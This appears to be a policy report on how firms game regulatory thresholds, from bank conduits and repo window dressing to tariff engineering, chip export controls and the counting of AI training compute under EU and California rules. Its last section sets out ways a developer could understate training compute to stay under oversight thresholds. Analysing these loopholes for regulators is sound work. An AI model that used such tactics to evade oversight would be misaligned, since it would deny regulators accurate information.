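Acharya and colleagues also tested whether banks short of capital used conduits more, and found no statistically significant relationship when they measured capital by the regulatory ratio. They had expected this ratio to understate any relationship and cited Goodhart's law to explain why. Banks short of capital used conduits to keep the ratio up, so it no longer showed which banks were short. The researchers did find a relationship when they used a plainer measure, equity as a share of total assets. A bank one standard deviation higher on this measure had about 40 percent less conduit exposure than the average. Some of that difference could be mechanical, because the test also measured conduit exposure relative to equity. But the same test found no significant relationship for credit guarantees, which saved no capital. Over the same years, the sample's total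 assets rose from 1.8 to 2.2 times its risk-weighted assets, so the regulatory figure covered less of what the banks owned.

American accountants tried to close the gap first. In 2003, after the energy company Enron had used similar vehicles to hide debt before going bankrupt, the US accounting standards board told banks to put conduits back on their balance sheets. Bank regulators responded in July 2004 by permanently excluding those assets from the risk-weighted total and charging the one-tenth rate instead. US banks also had to meet a second test, based on capital relative to total assets, but it did little good because they could cheaply avoid it too, by selling a note that covered the conduit's expected losses. Past defaults had been rare, so the expected losses were tiny, and by one industry estimate the notes came to about 0.1 percent of conduit assets, or $10 million for a conduit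 of $10 billion. Citibank restructured two large conduits this way and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

In August 2007 investors began refusing to renew the paper, and the market shrank by more than a third in five months. Every investor with a liquidity guarantee got their money back. The banks took most of the losses, which Acharya and colleagues put at $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming conduit assets lost 5 to 15 percent of their value. Citigroup had sponsored $93 billion of paper, more than its $91 billion of regulatory capital. The damage Campbell warned about occurred here too, because banks had built up a trillion dollars of long-term assets that depended on finding new lenders every month.

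### Reporting dates and averages

Conduits had to operate all year, but a rule that measures a bank on one day allows a cheaper response called window dressing, in which the bank shrinks before that day and grows back afterwards.

Much of this takes place in the market for repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a dealer sells a security and agrees to buy it back soon, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. This is effectively a loan with the security as collateral, and it normally stays on the dealer's balance sheet. The investment bank Lehman Brothers used a version called Repo 105, accepting cash worth about 5 percent less than the securities it handed over. That discount was large enough to let Lehman record the deal as a sale, although it still had to buy the securities back. Munyan (2015) writes in *Short-Term Funding Markets and Systemic Risk* that Lehman hid up to $50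 billion this way at the end of each quarter before it collapsed in September 2008.

Repo 105 was close to misreporting because Lehman's obligations did not change. Other dealers actually shrank their balance sheets for a few days. *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (Munyan, 2015) used confidential daily records from July 2008 to July 2014. On average, dealers owned by non-US banks withdrew $170 billion from one large part of the US repo market before each quarter-end, about a tenth of the total, and returned soon after. By comparison, the whole market fell by only $76 billion in the turmoil of 2008. Banks with more debt relative to their capital withdrew more. To check whether lenders were the cause, Munyan compared how the same lender dealt with different borrowers.

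The withdrawals affected other markets. Dealers sold bonds heavily in the last days of a quarter and bought them back at the start of the next, and each time money market funds were left with about $20 billion they couldn't invest anywhere.

Dealers owned by US banks showed no comparable dip. US banks had to report their average balance sheet over the quarter as well as the figure on the last day, whereas the non-US banks reported only the last-day figure. Munyan considers this the most likely reason for the difference, though he says other differences in regulation may have contributed.

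A daily average is harder to manipulate than a quarter-end figure. A quarter has about 62 trading days, so a bank that cuts its borrowing by $62 billion on the last day alone lowers its quarter-end figure by $62 billion but its daily average by only $1 billion. To lower the average by the full $62 billion, it would have to borrow less on every day of the quarter and give up a quarter's profit on that business. The bank would then actually be smaller, which is the rule's purpose. Publishing both figures also lets outsiders see any gap between them.

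Averaging prevents this kind of gaming only if the average includes enough days. The corset used a three-month average, but banks could apparently still improve it by moving loans over each monthly reporting date. If a rule averages the four quarter-ends of a year, a bank that improves its figures only for the last one gets a quarter of the benefit it would get if only that date counted. Under a daily average, improving the figures for that one day would give it less than half a percent.

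After 2008 the Basel Committee added a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposure without risk weights, and let countries choose how to calculate it. European banks could use quarter-end positions while US banks had to use averages, which created something close to a natural experiment. According to *The Regulatory and Monetary Policy Nexus in the Repo Market*, regional differences in how countries adopted the post-crisis rules increased European dealers' window dressing by 80 percent. In 2019 the Basel Committee responded by requiring banks to disclose daily averages for repos and similar transactions.

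Averaging does not fully explain window dressing. Bostrom, Bowman and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Happens on Quarter-Ends in the Repo Market* that window dressing appears to predate the leverage ratio and also occurs at many month-ends that aren't quarter-ends. They think different dealers are probably reacting to different rules. In recent years the quarter-end fall in borrowing by foreign banks has hardly changed, and a few large foreign dealers account for most of the decline in that part of the market. Both US and foreign dealers also move loans into central clearing at quarter-end, where they can offset what they lend against what they borrow and report only the difference. This shift exceeded $250 billion at each of the last two quarter-ends in their data. Averaging would reduce the reward for doing this on a single day, but a dealer could still gain by centrally clearing more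 of its loans all the time.

### Size thresholds and the evidence from bunching

Many rules apply only above a certain size. US law, for instance, requires companies to notify the antitrust authorities before completing mergers worth more than a set amount. If companies game such a threshold, there should be unusually many deals just below it, which economists call bunching. But it is hard to know how many deals there would have been without the rule.

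Researchers usually use deals further from the threshold to estimate the counterfactual distribution, which is how many deals there would have been at each value if nobody had responded to the rule. They sort deals into narrow bands by value, set aside the bands near the threshold, fit a smooth curve to the rest, and extend it across the gap. The figures below are invented and assume a threshold of $100 million.

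| Deal value | Deals the curve predicts | Deals observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90–95 million | 42 | 46 | +4 |
| $95–100 million | 40 | 56 | +16 |
| $100–105 million | 38 | 24 | −14 |
| $105–110 million | 36 | 30 | −6 |

The bunching estimate is the number of observed deals below the threshold minus the number the curve predicts. Here the excess is 20 deals, or about 24 percent of the predicted number. Above the threshold there are 20 fewer deals than predicted, as we would expect if companies had lowered the value of 20 deals to avoid notification. If the shortfall above the threshold were larger than the excess below it, some companies might have abandoned their deals instead.

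The result depends on the curve. Buyers and sellers like round numbers, so some deals would bunch at $100 million under any law. Researchers can check for this when a legislature moves the threshold, because only bunching that the rule causes should move with it.

Even a sound estimate can't show whether companies bought less or merely reported a lower price, which is the problem Hungerman raised about incomes. It doesn't measure harm either, since the 20 deals might be between companies that barely compete. And it finds only responses near the threshold. If many companies restructured $300 million purchases so that none of the price counted, they would leave no gap just above $100 million, and the distribution might look smooth even though the rule was failing badly.

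The method needs many observations, and the world has few very large banks, so researchers studying them have used a different comparison. Since the crisis, the Basel Committee has scored each of the largest banks on how much its failure would damage the global financial system. The score combines 13 indicators and places the most important banks in buckets. Moving up a bucket raises a bank's capital requirement by 0.5 to 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets, so each boundary is a notch. Banks report the year-end values of the indicators.

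In *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) followed 70 of these banks from 2010 to 2022. They compared banks close to a bucket boundary, which had the most to gain from a slightly lower score, with banks further away. The two groups behaved broadly alike before the rules took effect in 2016. Afterwards, banks near a boundary cut their derivatives contracts much more at year-end than those further away. The estimate assumes that they would have continued to behave alike without the rules, just as a bunching estimate assumes a smooth curve.

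They conclude that the rules cause about half of the year-end fall in these contracts. That is about €30 trillion in face value, or 5 percent of the global total. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, a summary published four months later, gave a range of 3 to 5 percent. Face value is much larger than the money at risk, so the €30 trillion figure overstates the change's economic importance. These contracts contribute less than 7 percent of a bank's score, which suggests that banks found them cheap to cut. The evidence for repos was weaker.

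A study from Germany's central bank (Pliszka and Schlam, 2025) found that banks classed as globally important reduced their year-end exposures by about twice as much as other banks and restored them early the next year. The effect was strongest among banks near a threshold and those with high capital surcharges. The Financial Services Forum, a trade group for large US banks, has questioned the evidence for such window dressing. Its members have a stake in this because US regulators have cited window dressing as a reason to make them calculate their importance scores from daily figures.

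Window dressing changes which banks have to hold more capital. Naylor and colleagues cite estimates by Garcia and others that, between 2014 and 2020, up to 13 European banks had lower capital requirements because they shrank at year-end, and three of these escaped the classification. Each bank's score also depends on its size relative to the others, so when some banks shrink at year-end, those that don't look more important.

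The year-end figures still capture most of the activity. If the 5 percent is half of the total fall, about nine-tenths of the contracts remain on the books on the reporting date. A regulator can use such a figure to separate very large banks from medium-sized ones, but it is much less reliable for deciding which side of a boundary a bank belongs on. The trade publication Finadium reported that in March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed basing the scores on averages over the whole year.

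### What made gaming cheap or costly

The cost of window dressing depended most on how long a bank had to keep its figure down. A dealer could leave the repo market for a few days and lose little business, while a bank subject to daily averages would have had to stay away for months. The type of bank also mattered. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022), in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, found more year-end window dressing among banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. Other research that Naylor and colleagues review found that banks active in capital markets could window-dress more easily than retail banks, presumably because a bank can let an overnight loan to a hedge fund lapse but can't call in a household's mortgage at year-end.

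Banks subject to the corset and the capital rules needed a longer-lasting method, so they found close substitutes that the rules treated differently. They used guaranteed bills in place of deposits and liquidity guarantees in place of credit guarantees. Spain and Portugal removed the advantage of liquidity guarantees by treating both kinds of guarantee alike. They could do this because regulators could read the contracts that set out the conduit's assets and the bank's obligations. The Bank of England had a harder problem because companies could have replaced bank bills with loans it could not count.

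Sometimes a second limit restricted gaming. Discount houses could lend to companies only up to twenty times their own capital, and banks paid significant penalties under the corset only when the houses were close to that limit and the banks were short of required reserves. The corset became effective once banks had used up the houses' lending capacity. Conduits had no comparable limit until investors stopped buying their commercial paper.

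Training compute accumulates over an entire run, so a developer gains nothing by pausing on a particular date. The count is more like a daily average than a quarter-end balance, so quarter-end window dressing is a poor guide to how developers might game it. Bank bills and conduits are closer precedents, because banks used them to move activity into a form that the rule did not count and could leave it there for years.

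## Gaming of thresholds in tariffs and export controls

A tariff sets a rate of duty for each kind of product, so an importer may pay less by altering a product before it reaches customs. Lawyers call this tariff engineering. US courts have allowed it since the nineteenth century, but they have had to decide when an alteration is so slight or short-lived that the importer is misdescribing the goods. Export controls create a similar incentive, because a company may be able to sell a computer or chip abroad without a licence if it makes the product less powerful.

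### Lawful redesign and disguise

In 1881 the US Supreme Court considered sugar that a manufacturer had darkened with molasses because lighter sugar carried a higher duty. It held that this was not fraud as long as the goods were "truly invoiced and freely and honestly exposed" to customs officers. Ten years later it let a manufacturer mix 6 percent cotton into woollen garments to get a lower rate. The customs collector had objected, probably correctly, that so little cotton did not change the character of the goods, but the cotton was a real and permanent part of them.

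The Court of International Trade's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* (2017) reviews these rulings along with several closer cases.

| Case | What the importer did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falk v. Robertson (1890) | Hid good tobacco in a bale of poor tobacco and claimed the lower rate for all of it | Fraud |
| United States v. Schoverling (1892) | Brought in gunstocks while another importer brought in the barrels | Lawful; duty on gunstocks only |
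| United States v. Irwin (1897) | Brought in stocks and barrels together on one ship | Duty on complete guns |
| United States v. Citroen (1912) | Brought in 37 loose pearls that the owner had worn as a necklace and later had strung again | Lawful; not taxed as strung pearls |
| Heartland By-Products v. United States (2001) | Added molasses to sugar syrup to avoid a quota, then extracted it after import | Customs could treat it as ordinary syrup |

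Customs officers normally classify a product in the condition in which it arrives, regardless of what the importer did to it before or plans to do afterwards. This makes the duty predictable, but it also lets importers reduce it by changing how they ship their goods. For example, whether customs officers classified a stock and a barrel as a gun depended on who imported the parts and on which ship. Birch, the hypothetical developer, relied on the same kind of rule when it split its training run between two companies.

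The sugar syrup was a harder case for the rule, because the company added molasses only to take it out again. The trade court ruled for the company because it considered an importer's motive irrelevant. The appeals court reversed on a narrow ground, accepting Customs' view that molasses was a "foreign substance" under the tariff and so did not count. One appeals judge would have gone further, calling the syrup "a fictitious product" because adding and removing the molasses had no manufacturing or commercial purpose.

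### Ford's removable seats

The United States charges a 25 percent duty on imported cargo vans and 2.5 percent on passenger vehicles. The higher rate, known as the chicken tax, dates from the 1960s, when the US government retaliated against European duties on American chicken. On a van worth $20,000, the difference is $4,500.

In 2009 Ford began importing the Transit Connect van from its factory in Turkey. Customers ordered a two-seat cargo van, but Ford shipped it with a second row of seats and declared it as a passenger vehicle. After the vans cleared customs but before they left the port, a contractor removed the second-row seats and their seat belts, bolted a steel panel over the footwell and laid a cargo mat. Customs found that removing the seats took less than a minute.

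Ford also made these seats cheaper over time. It first removed the headrests and the mechanism for folding the seats forward. In the next version it removed four of the seven support wires in the seat back and switched to a cheaper fabric. It did no consumer testing. It had already hired the contractor to discard all the seats. It also considered taping some windows in place so that they would be easier to remove, but decided against it.

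The trade court ruled for Ford in 2017, reasoning that a cheap seat still counts as a seat and that what happened after import didn't matter. It also warned that duties would become slow and uncertain to administer if customs officers had to judge whether each manufacturing step was genuine.

Two years later, the Federal Circuit reversed that ruling in *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019). The lower rate applied to vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons", and the court held that this wording requires considering intended use. Ford had a reasonable argument based on the van's structure, since it shared its chassis and drivetrain with a passenger car. But the court described the rear seats as a sham and noted that Ford's brochures advertised 129.6 cubic feet of cargo space behind the front row.

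The court didn't decide whether Ford had used a "disguise or artifice", the traditional term for customs fraud of this kind. *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019), a post on a customs law blog, called this the most important part of the decision because it left tariff engineering as lawful as before. Ford lost because of the word "designed". If Congress had defined a passenger vehicle as one that arrives with two rows of seats, the same vans would probably have qualified. A purely numerical threshold is closer to this hypothetical definition than to the actual one.

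The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and in March 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million. The Justice Department alleged that Ford misclassified hundreds of thousands of vans between 2009 and 2013 and understated the value of some (*Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty*). No court ruled on those claims. Ford told Reuters that it admitted no liability and strongly disagreed with many of the government's characterizations (*Ford to pay $365m in US import tariff evasion case*, 2024).

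According to Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay 365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024), about $183.5 million of the payment was for lost duties and the rest was penalties. The settlement also requires Ford to ask Customs how it will classify certain vans that Ford starts importing over the next five years. A customs lawyer quoted in the article called the settlement "rather gentlemanly", and the description fits, because the penalty was slightly smaller than the unpaid duty and Ford paid about twice what it would have owed. Ignoring legal costs, interest and damage to its reputation, an importer that expected those terms would save money on average if its chance of getting caught was below 50%.

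In the terms used for AI developers, putting cotton in the woollen garments was redesign. The government alleges that Ford declared cargo vans as something else, which would be misreporting. The case is hard because the seats existed and any inspector could see them. Customs needed Ford's contracts, brochures and engineering documents to show what the seats were for, and the appeals court ruled more than seven years after the disputed shipment of December 2011.

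### The exemption for small parcels

Tariffs can also depend on the value of a shipment. For most of a century the United States let in low-value goods duty-free because collecting the duty cost the government too much relative to the revenue. The limit was $1 in 1938 and $200 by 2015. Congress then raised it to $800 for the goods one person imports in a day, effective March 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *Imports and the Section 321 (De Minimis) Exemption* (2025) shows that lawmakers originally wanted to save officials trouble, and from the 1990s also wanted to make trade cheaper for businesses and consumers.

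Suppose a foreign retailer sells 1,000 shirts in America at $20 each. If it ships them to an American warehouse in one container, it owes duty on a $20,000 shipment. If it mails each shirt directly to the customer, it owes no duty, because each parcel is worth only $20. Congress had anticipated a simpler version of this and denied the exemption for low-value shipments to anyone who split "a single order or contract" into separate lots to qualify, but that doesn't stop the retailer, because 1,000 customers really did place 1,000 orders.

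A compliance director at a customs broker told ProPublica that companies were restructuring to take advantage of the exemption. Customs handled about 120 million exempt shipments in the 2013 fiscal year and 685 million in 2022, while the value of all US imports grew by only 14 percent after inflation. The number of exempt shipments passed 1 billion in 2023. Reuters counted about 1.37 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, roughly ten times its 2015 figure of 134 million. The Congressional Research Service puts the 2015 figure at 153 million, which would make the increase about ninefold.

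Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2024), in *The Value of De Minimis Imports*, looked for bunching at the threshold. They used records from three global carriers to compare shipments to the United States with shipments to other rich countries, before and after the US threshold rose from $200 to $800 in 2016. After the change, the share of US shipments worth just under $800 rose sharply, and the share just above it fell by 24 percent. A preference for round prices can't easily explain this, because $800 was just as round before the change and shipments to the other countries provide a comparison. The response was stronger for goods from China, which faced higher tariffs. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal conclude that some sellers cut their prices to get under the threshold, and they checked that split packages were not producing the result.

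But few parcels were worth close to $800. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, points out that the average exempt shipment was worth $54, which would also have qualified under the old $200 limit. It attributes the boom to the 2018 US tariffs on Chinese goods, which made the existing exemption more valuable. Bunching estimates would miss much of this effect, a very large example of the weakness mentioned earlier. There was a measurable response at $800, but most of the change came from companies that moved their whole business far below the threshold.

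The costs that importers avoided help explain why. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal estimate that without the exemption a Chinese parcel would have faced a tariff of about 15 percent and a processing fee of $23.19. A $54 parcel would have incurred about $8 in tariff and $23 in fees, more than half the value of its contents. A retailer importing a container of shirts could spread the fee across all of them, but a direct seller shipping a single shirt could not. Much of this trade would therefore have made no commercial sense without the exemption.

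Whether all of this was gaming depends on what Congress wanted. If it wanted to collect duty on commercial imports, the retailer with 1,000 parcels defeated the rule. But Congress raised the limit in 2015 partly because it expected cheap imports to benefit consumers, and they did. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal estimate that ending the exemption would cost Americans $10.9 billion to $13.0 billion a year. Average tariffs on direct shipments would rise from 0.5 to 11.8 percent in the poorest areas and from 1.5 to 6.5 percent in the richest.

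Customs officials had another objection, closer to the concern about AI models. Exempt parcels arrived with much less paperwork, so officers knew less about what was in them, and critics worried about narcotics and goods made with forced labour. Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said in 2024 that the exemption rested on "a false premise that low value means low risk". Congress had chosen value to decide which duties were worth collecting. As the parcels multiplied, value also came to determine how closely officials could check for dangerous goods, even though it was a poor proxy for danger.

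The Trump administration ended the exemption for goods from China and Hong Kong on May 2, 2025, and for all other countries on August 29 (Fredly 2025, *$1 Billion Collected Since Low-Cost Shipments Loophole Closed, CBP Says*). On August 29, postal shipments to the United States were down 81 percent, according to United Nations figures reported by Reuters (Baertlein 2025). Much of that fall may have been temporary, because the change severely disrupted the mail. By mid-December, customs had collected over $1 billion on more than 246 million low-cost shipments, according to the trade publication Supply Chain Dive. That is about $4 per shipment, an amount so small that Congress had once thought such duties not worth collecting.

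### Computer export limits in the 1990s

During the 1990s the United States restricted exports of powerful computers that other countries might use to design missiles or nuclear weapons. It measured computing power in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, and counted any computer above the limit as a supercomputer. MTOPS measured the hardware's theoretical maximum speed rather than its speed when running useful programs.

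*The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives the successive limits.

| Year | Limit in MTOPS | Multiple of the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| 2000 | 85,000 | 3.0 |

The final limit was 436 times the first, doubling about once a year. It rose mainly because ordinary computers kept improving, including those made outside the United States. A limit that had once covered only exceptional machines came to cover ones that foreign buyers could get elsewhere, so American manufacturers lost sales and the buyers still got computers. This was drift, because engineers made processors faster to sell better computers, not to escape export controls.

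Drift may not account for the whole increase. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* cites the rule of thumb that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles about every two years. At that rate, it would have grown about 23-fold between 1991 and 2000, far less than the limit did. The comparison is rough, because theoretical speed differs from value for money and the 1991 limit may have been strict to begin with. Still, it suggests that the government was relaxing its policy as well as keeping up with technology. Pressure from manufacturers losing business abroad would have encouraged this.

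In the late 1990s engineers found ways to link many commercial computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. If the limit was 7,000 MTOPS, for example, a buyer could legally import ten machines rated at 6,000 each and link them into a cluster with a theoretical rating of 60,000. The cluster would run some programs much more slowly than a single machine with that rating, because its parts had to exchange data over a network. The difference might be small for programs that divided neatly into separate pieces.

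Building a cluster could be either drift or gaming. It was drift when a university built one because it was cheaper than a supercomputer. A weapons laboratory that bought the same ten machines because it could not get a licence for a larger one was gaming the limit by splitting its purchase, as the importers of gunstocks and barrels did. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* attributes the failure of the controls to technological progress and doesn't estimate how many buyers were trying to avoid the limit. Their motives hardly mattered to the government, because once clusters were practical, no limit on individual computers could work unless it was low enough to cover machines that everyone sold.

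The government kept the controls anyway, and continued to use MTOPS until 2006, when it switched to weighted teraflops, which counts trillions of floating-point operations per second. By then the old measure had borne little relation to the purpose of the controls for nearly seven years, and many people thought the controls were useless or even harmful. Raising the limit had dealt with faster computers for a while, but it did nothing about clusters, where the problem was the measure itself.

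### Chips designed for the Chinese market

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for exports of advanced AI chips to China. It set limits on a chip's performance and on its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. MTOPS had left out interconnect speed, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, so a chip's value depends partly on how well it works in a cluster.

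Nvidia modified its two leading chips, the A100 and the H100, to comply with the export controls, and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and the H800. It slowed the connections between chips enough to put them outside the rule, without reducing their computing speed by as much.

The buyer might lose little performance from this. Suppose each step of a training run takes 100 milliseconds, of which the chips spend 80 on arithmetic and 20 waiting for data from one another. If the connections between chips lose a third of their speed, the waiting time rises to 30 milliseconds and the step takes 110. The cluster then does about 9 percent less work per hour. If waiting had taken up half of the original step, the same change would reduce output by 20 percent. Engineers can often reduce the loss by letting chips calculate while they wait.

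*The Governance Misspecification Problem* says that the modified chips still provided "significant utility" to Chinese buyers who wanted to train advanced models. On October 17, 2023, the Commerce Department announced a rule that barred sales of the chips in China. The department waived the normal 30-day waiting period, and the rule took effect in less than a week. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a "cut line" in a way that still let China do AI, she would "control it the very next day".

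The second rule came a year after the first. That was fast compared with the computer controls, which stayed in force for nearly seven years after they had stopped working. But a new rule stops only later sales and doesn't affect chips that customers have already installed, so a seller with a legal product has a strong incentive to ship as many as it can before the limit changes. A buyer of A800s could use them for years, whereas banks that shrank their balance sheets at year-end benefited only until the next reporting date.

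The 2023 rule replaced the interconnect speed test with tests of total processing performance and performance density. Total processing performance combines the number of operations a chip performs per second with the length of the numbers it works on. Performance density is that total divided by the chip's area. Without a density test, a manufacturer could make smaller chips that each fell below the limit on total performance, and buyers could combine them, as buyers had done with computers in the 1990s.

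Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed under both of the new limits but had high memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, which the limits did not count. High bandwidth is especially useful for running a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it produces an answer, and often spends more time on that than on arithmetic. Training makes heavier use of arithmetic. A chip with high bandwidth but limited arithmetic speed therefore loses more of its value for training a large model than for serving one to customers or having it reason at length about each request. Whether the H20 defeated the purpose of the rule depends on which of those uses the government most wanted to prevent.

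Chipmakers can reasonably answer the charge of gaming by saying that a performance limit defines what they may sell. If they weaken a chip to comply, China gets a weaker chip, which is partly what the government intended. A seller that lowers performance to the legal maximum is like a driver who slows to the speed limit. The government could have banned all chip exports to China but didn't, so it must have expected some trade below the limit.

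How convincing this is depends on how much the redesign takes away and whether the buyer can get it back. The woollen garments lost almost nothing when the manufacturer added 6 percent cotton, and Ford's contractor could undo the change to a van in minutes. A chip with permanently lower performance is a different product, and a buyer who needs the missing performance has to buy, house and power more chips. If a legal chip does half the work of a banned one and costs the same, the buyer pays about twice as much for hardware. That would stop a small company and slow down a large one, but a government that considered the project a matter of national security might pay.

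Raimondo asked what the buyer could do with the chip and promised to change the rule for future sales, whereas the customs courts asked what an importer had designed a product for and applied the answer to goods that had already arrived. Her approach avoids years of litigation over a company's motives, but the company keeps whatever it earned before the change. It works equally well against drift, because officials can restrict a chip that has become dangerous without showing that anyone designed it to escape the rule.

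*The Governance Misspecification Problem* argues that drift will affect chip limits in both directions, as it does training thresholds. The controls will block sales of chips that buyers can easily get outside the United States, and chips that are now safely below the limits will become good enough for work the government hoped to prevent.

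## How training compute is counted and how the count can be lowered

A developer has to calculate from its own records how many operations it used to train an AI model, because nobody can find out by testing the finished model. Chip speed is easier to check, since the manufacturer publishes it and an official can test a sample. Both the method of calculating training operations and the counting rules leave the developer some choice.

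### Two methods of estimation

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers may estimate training compute from the model or from the hardware.

The estimate from the model needs two numbers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores what it has learned in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Training compute is therefore

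C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens.

A hypothetical developer, Elm, trains a model that uses 5 × 10^11 parameters for each token on 3 × 10^13 tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10^25 operations, 10 percent below California's threshold. Elm then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. If this takes another 1.5 × 10^25 operations, the total is 1.05 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

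The estimate from the hardware is

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve on average. Utilisation falls well short of 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If Elm's main run used 20,000 Nvidia H100s for 132 days at 40 percent utilisation, and each has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14, the result is again 9 × 10^25.

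Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose checking a declared compute figure by comparing the results of the two methods in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research service. Agreement is some evidence that the figure is right, but each method depends on a number that outsiders seldom know.

For the model-based method, that number is often the parameter count. The Commission gives the formula for dense models, in which every token uses every parameter. Models called mixtures of experts send each token through only some of their parameters. Elm's model might contain 2 × 10^12 parameters in total and use a quarter of them for each token. Putting the total into the formula would give 3.6 × 10^26 operations, four times too many, because it would count parameters that the token doesn't use. The Commission's more general method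 avoids this error by multiplying the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass.

The unknown in a hardware-based estimate of training compute is utilisation. To illustrate the method, the Commission took the 370,000 H100 hours that the developer of an unnamed model had disclosed, assumed 50 percent utilisation, and estimated 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At 35 percent utilisation, the estimate would have been 4.6 × 10^23.

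### What the two laws count

The EU AI Act's threshold refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. The Commission says developers should generally count everything that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it lists exceptions. The California Legislature counted the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset), reinforcement learning or other material modifications. It listed no exceptions and did not mention most of the items below.

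| Computation | Does the EU count it? | Does California count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Yes | Yes |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | No rule |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | No rule |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No | No rule |
| Training a reward model | No | No rule |
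| Training behind weights taken from another model | Yes | Unclear |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | No rule |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No | No rule |

The Commission will base its enforcement on its guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The Commission may have revised the guidelines since 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, mentions 2026 guidelines on general-purpose models but gives two different dates for them.

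Synthetic data is material that a model generates for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission wants it to count the operations used to generate all 100. If the developer discards the results of a failed experiment in generating data, it need not count those operations. This distinction may be hard to apply. Suppose a developer uses a model with 500 billion parameters to generate ten batches of 10^12 tokens each, then trains on only one. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so each batch takes about 10^24 operations. The nine unused batches take about 9 × 10^24, or 90% of the EU's threshold of 10^25, and the developer could describe them either as discarded samples, which count, or as failed experiments, which don't. Logging the purpose of each batch before anyone saw the results would make it harder to change the description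 afterwards.

Engineers may find that a training run has gone wrong and return to a copy of the model saved ten days earlier. The abandoned work has no effect on the final parameters. The Commission excludes computation that helps only through lessons people learn from it, so the abandoned work probably doesn't count. The model-based method leaves it out automatically, but the hardware method includes it unless the developer subtracts it. For Elm, ten days of training come to 6.8 × 10^24 operations. California's lawmakers didn't say whether the "original training run" includes abandoned work.

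California's threshold counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't avoid it by training with integer arithmetic. The EU threshold refers only to floating-point operations, so it may leave this option open. The Commission tells developers to count floating-point operations equally whatever their precision, so they can't give less weight to low-precision ones, but it does not mention integers.

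### The error margin and the time of notification

In the EU, a developer must estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep monitoring the total during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, but *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that it had not committed to an update, even though tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months.

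The estimate has to be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A developer that reports 9.9 × 10^24 might therefore have used almost 1.29 × 10^25. By reporting the low end of its error range, a developer could report a run of up to 1.3 times the threshold as below it, without trimming the run. By comparison, trimming a run to avoid a compliance cost of 1 percent of the compute bill was worthwhile only up to 1.16 times the threshold.

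Such a developer would be misreporting, because the Commission asks for the developer's best judgement, not the lowest defensible number. Proving it would take planning documents or internal messages with a higher figure. The Commission could remove the advantage by requiring notification whenever the top of the error range exceeds 10^25, which corresponds to a reported figure of about 7.7 × 10^24. More developers would then have to notify, including some whose models' true compute was below the threshold.

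California's act specifies no margin and does not require developers to notify the state before training. Developers don't have to disclose the number of operations, even in the transparency report they publish at release. A developer that decides it is below the threshold files nothing, so the state has no figure to check. Among employees who report violations, the act protects only those whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who runs the training cluster and knows the real count might not qualify.

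European officials can obtain more information. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers computing resources and energy use, and must give it to the EU's AI Office on request. This requirement reaches models well below 10^25 operations, since the Commission generally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose once its training exceeds 10^23. But developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. A developer that releases its model openly and estimates its compute at 9.9 × 10^24 therefore need not keep the documentation that might show the estimate is wrong. The EU could close this gap by requiring all developers near the threshold to keep compute records, whatever the licence.

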